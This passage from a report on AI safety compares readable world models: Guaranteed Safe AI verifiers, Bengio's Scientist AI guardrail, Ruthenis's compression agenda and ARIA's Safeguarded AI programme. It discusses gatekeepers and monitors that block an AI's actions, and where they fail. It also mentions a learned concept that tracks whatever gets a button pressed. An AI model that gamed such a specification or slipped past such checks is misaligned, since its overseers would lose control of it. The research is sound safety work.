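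In 2024 Makelov and colleagues described a similar case, in which illusions rely on a direction with no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a direction doesn't in itself make an interpretation wrong. Sutter and colleagues say the mistake is joining two causally unrelated directions. But they define "causally unrelated" only informally, so researchers can still disagree whenever a variable is plausible.

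### What a claim about the diamond would need

A successful swap test is therefore weak evidence on its own that a network contains a particular causal model. The evidence is much stronger if the map is simple and works on new inputs, and if the same procedure fails on a network with random weights. Researchers should also check that removing the variable harms performance on the task and that ordinary inputs already lie where the model predicts. The carry variable would have looked convincing without the last two checks.

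With these precautions, swap tests could distinguish two variables that get identical labels in the vault. The human simulator's conclusion is calculated from the predicted video, so changing that conclusion should not change the video. Changing the predictor's own variable for the diamond's location should change the video whenever the camera works. But a parasite feature could also pass this test by combining a direction that reflects what a person would conclude with another that controls the video.

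A swap test also requires someone to say in advance what the swap should do. People can do that for a thief who covers the camera, but not for an attack that depends on physics they don't know, because their high-level model has no variable for it.

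## World models written for people to read: three proposals

Researchers could build a world model in which anyone can look up where the diamond is, instead of searching a trained network for it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for proof that an AI's actions are safe according to an explicit model of the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes and has no goals of its own. In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis (2025) hopes to compress a huge amount of data into one readable program.

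| | Guaranteed Safe AI | Scientist AI | Standalone world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model consists of | Probabilistic programs or other mathematical models | Many possible causal theories, each with a probability | One very large program |
| What writes it | Experts, AI systems or both | A neural network | A compression process that nobody has designed yet |
| How people check it | Expert audits, data and monitoring during use | Comparison with data, and questions about each explanation | It has to reproduce its data exactly, and people can read it |
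| Where values come in | A formal safety specification | A limit on the probability of harm | Outside the model, when people use its knowledge |

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A Guaranteed Safe AI system adds three components to an AI. The world model predicts how each of the AI's possible outputs would affect its surroundings. The safety specification uses the world model's variables to define which effects are acceptable. The verifier tries to prove that the AI meets the specification, or at least to put an upper limit on the probability that it won't. An output takes effect only if the verifier approves it, so the AI can remain a black box.

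Without a world model, a verifier could prove only things about the outputs, such as that a robot's arm never receives a command to move faster than a certain speed. It could not prove that the arm won't hit somebody, because that depends on where people are and what they do next.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider probabilistic programs a promising language for such models. These are ordinary computer programs that can also make random choices. Part of the earlier sprinkler example would look like this:

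```
rain = flip(0.5)
sprinkler = flip(0.5)
wet = flip(0.9) if rain or sprinkler else flip(0.1)
```

Running the program many times gives the probability of each outcome. To intervene by soaking the ground with a hose, we replace the third line with "wet = true" and leave the first two unchanged. Someone with a little programming experience can see what the variables mean and what affects what.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of getting a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

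- *Level 0.* There is no world model, and the assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data.
- *Level 1.* The model is a trained black-box simulator, like the video predictor in the vault.
- *Level 2.* A learned system generates causal models. People test it by checking whether it takes models from the scientific literature seriously enough.
- *Level 3.* Human experts have fully audited the causal models, whoever or whatever wrote them.
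- *Level 4.* There is a proof that the model is a faithful simplification of the laws of physics.
- *Level 5.* No world model is necessary, because the specification holds in every possible world.

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, but writing one by hand for an economy or an ecosystem may be impossible. Language models could write these models as programs instead. Because language models learned from code that people wrote, their programs may be readable by default. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the main difficulty to be accuracy, which is the opposite of the problem with the orbit network.

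Even level 4 would leave gaps. For instance, whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells contain, which nobody can deduce from the laws of physics alone. Somebody would still have to infer those facts from observations.

### Putting safety into the model's terms

Some specifications are easy to write once the model exists, such as a requirement that a drone stay within a certain region. "Never give harmful advice" is much harder, because it needs a definition of harm and a world model detailed enough to predict what people will do with the advice. A simpler stand-in for harm may work in normal situations but fail once a capable AI searches for plans that satisfy it.

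Dalrymple and colleagues also rank specifications, from no specification (level 0) to a complete account of everything people might want in every context (level 7). At level 4, the specification is a logical formula in which some terms are neural networks that have learned to recognise human concepts. The strawberry problem could return here, because even if the formula "There is a strawberry on the pedestal" is clear, a valid proof will guarantee the wrong thing if the network for "strawberry" has learned to detect whatever gets the button pressed. Higher levels avoid this by having people audit or write every part of the specification, which they can do only if they can express the concept in the model's variables.

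Some of the danger goes away if every specification must be possible to satisfy completely, because the AI then has no pressure to go further once it has met the specification. For example, "at least one strawberry" is allowed, but "as many strawberries as possible" isn't.

The verifier has the longest scale, from level 0 to level 10. The lower levels are forms of testing. Level 9 provides a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 provides a proof short enough for people to follow. Dalrymple and colleagues think level 9 is sufficient for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof that no person could find or understand. But checking proofs this way doesn't help with the world model, because a program can confirm that a conclusion follows from the model's assumptions even if those assumptions are false.

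The paper's examples show that building a "world model" can take much more work than the term suggests. For an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA, the world model is the relationship between molecular structure and disease. For a medical AI, it includes a model of the human body. A complete version of either would be a huge scientific achievement in itself.

### ARIA's change of direction

Dalrymple started a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to develop these ideas. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning to produce AI systems that could use the tools, and applications. Success was supposed to help build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" of this kind.

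Nine teams received funding for applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of how pharmaceutical supply chains operate. This is world modelling at about level 3, with people choosing the variables and working out the connections.

The machine-learning part ended in 2025, shortly before ARIA was due to choose teams for its main phase. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for the machine-learning work to the tools.

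ARIA also cancelled the planned second phase of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't protect anyone from a model that people can run without it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann adds that early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She had by then succeeded Dalrymple, who became the programme's technical adviser. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure.

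Software is a good place to start because its "world" is unusually well understood. A programming language's rules define exactly what each instruction does, so a large part of the world model already exists. The operating system core seL4 is a precedent. It came with a formal proof and withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. But proving more programs correct won't show whether anyone can write an accurate model of an ecosystem, let alone learn one from camera footage.

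The programme still aims for broader models. Ammann wants a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physics, chance and neural networks, and compares this to the relational model of 1970, on which most modern databases are based. As AI takes over the proofs, people would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, using tools to find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. But Ammann notes that the causal structure of epidemics, climate and the economy is often uncertain, and that verification in these areas may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Checking for consistency alone would not rule out a model that has a cause and its effect reversed.

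### A scientist that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. He and his colleagues think the greatest dangers come from combining intelligence with goals, so they want a system that only estimates what is true. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would keep track of their uncertainty.

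In the formal version, the system assigns each theory T a probability given the data D,

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) P(T),

so a theory gains probability if it predicted the data well and if it was plausible to begin with. Suppose the theories are the three networks for X and Y from the start of the report, and each begins with a probability of one third. Passive records can't separate them, so each keeps that probability. If someone then asks for the chance that Y = 1 after do(X = 1), the answer is the average of the three predictions:

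(0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.6.

No network predicts 0.6, but the networks' predictions differ enough to show that the data haven't settled the question. Ten experiments would help a lot to settle it. If Y = 1 in eight of them, the probability of the network in which X causes Y would rise to about 77%, and the answer would rise to 0.73. Bengio and colleagues want the system to design such experiments, which people could then carry out.

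A cautious user might prefer the most pessimistic prediction of any theory that is still plausible. If Y = 1 means an accident, that prediction is 0.8 here. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this in their world models, because sometimes nobody can justify assigning a probability to each theory.

The Scientist AI would serve as a guardrail for another AI by estimating the probability that a proposed action causes various kinds of harm, and blocking the action if the risk exceeded a limit set by people. This makes the values part simple, provided that "harm" refers to the right variable. Bengio and colleagues want the system to explain what people do and say instead of imitating it. In the strawberry example, it would treat each press of the button as an event with possible causes, one of which is a plastic strawberry. This is better than predicting the label alone, because the model would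 contain both the fruit and the person's mistake. People would still need to know which of the two a question about "strawberries" refers to.

A system that only makes predictions can still affect the world. An election forecast, for example, may influence the election. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. This question is about an intervention, so the safety measure depends on having the right causal model.

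They also argue that more computing power would make the system safer, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation would bring the system closer to it. This is an advantage over objectives that a misaligned system could satisfy equally well. But the best solution is only the right set of probabilities for the given data and starting assumptions. With passive records of X and Y, it assigns a probability of one third to each network, however powerful the computer.

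It is less clear whether people could understand the theories. Bengio and colleagues expect them to be interpretable, like those of human science. But scientists have to explain their theories to one another, and a machine that formed theories only for its own use would not. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the possible remedy of favouring theories that a system can translate into ordinary language and back with little error. This would rule out theories that can't be put into words, but the words might not have their usual meanings. A theory that consistently used "strawberry" to mean "whatever gets the button pressed" could still be translated both ways accurately.

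The 2025 paper is a research plan, argued without equations. The most relevant published method is the generative flow network, a neural network that learns to propose theories in proportion to their probability. In 2022 Tristan Deleu and colleagues applied it to causal networks, where sampling good candidates is valuable because there are usually far too many to list. But the method searches for arrows between variables that somebody has already chosen, and the Scientist AI would also have to come up with the variables.

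### One program, found by compression

Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, doesn't expect the full alignment problem to be solved in time. He wants to build a world model that contains enough knowledge to get people out of danger, such as how to read neural networks or enhance human intelligence. The model would have no goals. Understanding it should be like studying a very large program while learning new physics from a textbook.

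Ruthenis argues that such a model is possible by starting with people, who can hold only a few things in mind at once but still understand bodies and economies. They break a system into parts, understand each part, and then treat that part as a single unit at the next level up. He infers that the world itself has a structure that can be described in a series of simple steps.

He also thinks the shortest description of the world would have this structure. If a thousand photographs show oak trees, it takes less space to describe an oak once and refer back to that description than to describe it again for each photograph. A good enough compression algorithm would therefore arrive at the concept of an oak, because it would store anything shared between parts of the data only once, at a higher level. This is close to the idea of a natural latent.

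To make the result readable, Ruthenis would measure the program's length in a language people know, such as Python. The best language for describing the universe might be completely alien, but the program would first have to define that language in Python, as briefly as possible. A neural network would make a long definition because every parameter adds to it, so he expects a chain of short definitions, each building on the ones before. A reader could pick any term and trace it back to plain Python.

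He divides the work into three subproblems.

| Subproblem | What it involves | Ruthenis's assessment in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction-learning | Finding the high-level variable behind a given set of low-level ones, such as a cell behind its molecules | The theory is well developed, and the problem looks highly tractable |
| "Truesight" | Recognising a known high-level variable when it appears in different low-level ones | He has a solid conceptual understanding but no formal version |
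| Dataset-assembly | Dividing raw data into sets of examples that share one structure | Almost untouched, with only some preliminary ideas |

For the first, he wants to split the information in a group of variables into redundant, unique and synergistic information. Two thermometers in the same room give redundant information about the temperature. If one of them also measures humidity, that information is unique to it. Information is synergistic if it takes both variables to get it, as when we need to see two coins to know whether they match. Ruthenis thinks once these terms have the right definitions, standard machine learning could do the rest.

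Truesight is necessary because things move. A glider in the Game of Life never stays in the same cells for long, and a pixel may show a strawberry in one frame and the table in the next, so a fixed rule from pixels to objects won't work. But the first two subproblems depend on each other. Learning what a glider is requires many examples of gliders, and collecting examples requires some way of recognising one. Dataset-assembly has to break this circle, and it is the part he has the least idea how to do. It is also very close to the problem this report began with, finding variables in sensory data.

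Some of Ruthenis's supporting arguments are weaker than he suggests. He argues that requiring a readable language adds at most a fixed amount to the length of the shortest program, because any general-purpose programming language can run programs from any other through an interpreter. But this doesn't limit how long the shortest program takes to find. No algorithm can find it for arbitrary data, so any practical method would have to use an approximation, which might lack the structure he expects. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code also produce notoriously unreadable programs. Ruthenis acknowledges this last problem and expects practical adjustments to reduce it.

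People are an imperfect precedent too, because most of us can recognise a friend's face but couldn't write down how. He concedes that parts of a person's world model may be accessible only through intuition, but argues that a model as understandable as our own would be good enough. That is probably true for most purposes, but a safety check might depend on one of the intuitive parts.

He originally aimed for solid intermediate results by the end of 2025 and a full solution by 2030. In the 2025 post, he optimistically estimated three to five years and offered $5 to $100 to anyone who found a flaw that changed his mind.

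The agenda leaves values out of the model, but a readable model would make them easier to specify. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a forum post, describes several ways to do this. People could find the concept they care about in the model and train an AI to pursue it. The concept might be "what people value", if the model contains that concept, or something narrower, such as doing what the person giving an instruction meant. People could also keep only an existing AI's world model and train a new decision-maker on top of it, or write the search for good plans by hand.

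### Game worlds in code

Small world models of this type already exist for games. PoE-World, a 2025 system by Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues, has a language model write many short programs that each predict one regularity, such as what happens when the player touches a ladder. The system then learns how much weight to give each program and multiplies their predictions. The researchers tested it on the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. PoE-World receives a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, so another program has to identify the player and the ladder first.

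*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) describes two related lines of work. In the first, agents keep a set of probabilistic programs as competing theories of a game, and can learn the game from about as much experience as a person needs. In the second, a system called AXIOM mastered arcade games within 10,000 steps. AXIOM models a game as a collection of objects but doesn't use a language model to write code. It starts from pixels, although the games have simple graphics.

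These systems show that readable models can learn quickly, which supports all three proposals. But arcade games make the task easier. A game has only a few kinds of object, and its rules are already a short program, so a short program that predicts it well must exist. Nobody knows whether one exists for an everyday setting such as a kitchen.

Da Costa and colleagues want agents to learn other agents' world models, including their preferences, and then act to fulfil those preferences. Their paper, a roadmap, suggests narrowing the search for a model by giving agents some basic knowledge in advance, as evolution seems to have done for infants.

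### Too large to read or too coarse to trust

A world model small enough for people to read may leave out details that matter for safety. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this trade-off may be real when the system being modelled includes people. They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would itself be a form of human-level AI.

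Their solution is to predict less. The model can contain a set of things a pedestrian might do instead of a single forecast, and the verifier has to show that the car is safe in every case. This keeps the model simple and makes its uncertainty explicit, but the AI may be unable to do much. If any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, the car is provably safe on a busy street only if it drives very slowly. To allow normal driving, somebody has to exclude some behaviour as too unlikely, and the guarantee then depends on that judgement.

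Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a world model can be simpler than a skilled agent. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a program that plays well is much more complicated, so the rules may be easier to understand than the program. This is a good reason to prefer a readable model to a readable AI. But chess has exact rules because people invented them, and the comparison doesn't show how long a model of a hospital would be. Dalrymple and colleagues call the question empirical.

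Another objection is that the world may be too chaotic for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI has to predict the world well to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, so if such an AI is possible, a good enough model must be possible too. This seems right about prediction, but people might still be unable to read the model. In the vault example, the difficulty was that the predictor modeled physics its operators didn't understand.

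Their other reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least lets people see and challenge those assumptions. Outsiders such as regulators could do this too, which would be hard with a network that only its developer can examine. I find this the most convincing argument for readable models, and it holds even if the proofs are weaker than hoped.

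How much weaker depends on errors in the model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that the AI is safe for n steps guarantees safety in the real world with a probability of only

(1 − ε)^n.

If each step has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of making no errors is about 90% over 100 steps but only about 37% over 1,000. To guarantee a 99% chance of no errors over 1,000 steps, the chance of error per step has to be about one in 100,000, and there must be good grounds for believing that figure.

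For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues would limit how long an AI can act before a new check, and monitor whether the world still behaves as the model predicts. If it doesn't, a simpler backup system takes over. This should catch many mistakes, but only those that affect something the monitor measures. In the earlier factory example, a model that left out the river could predict output perfectly for years, and the monitor would raise no alarm unless somebody had thought to put a sensor in the water.
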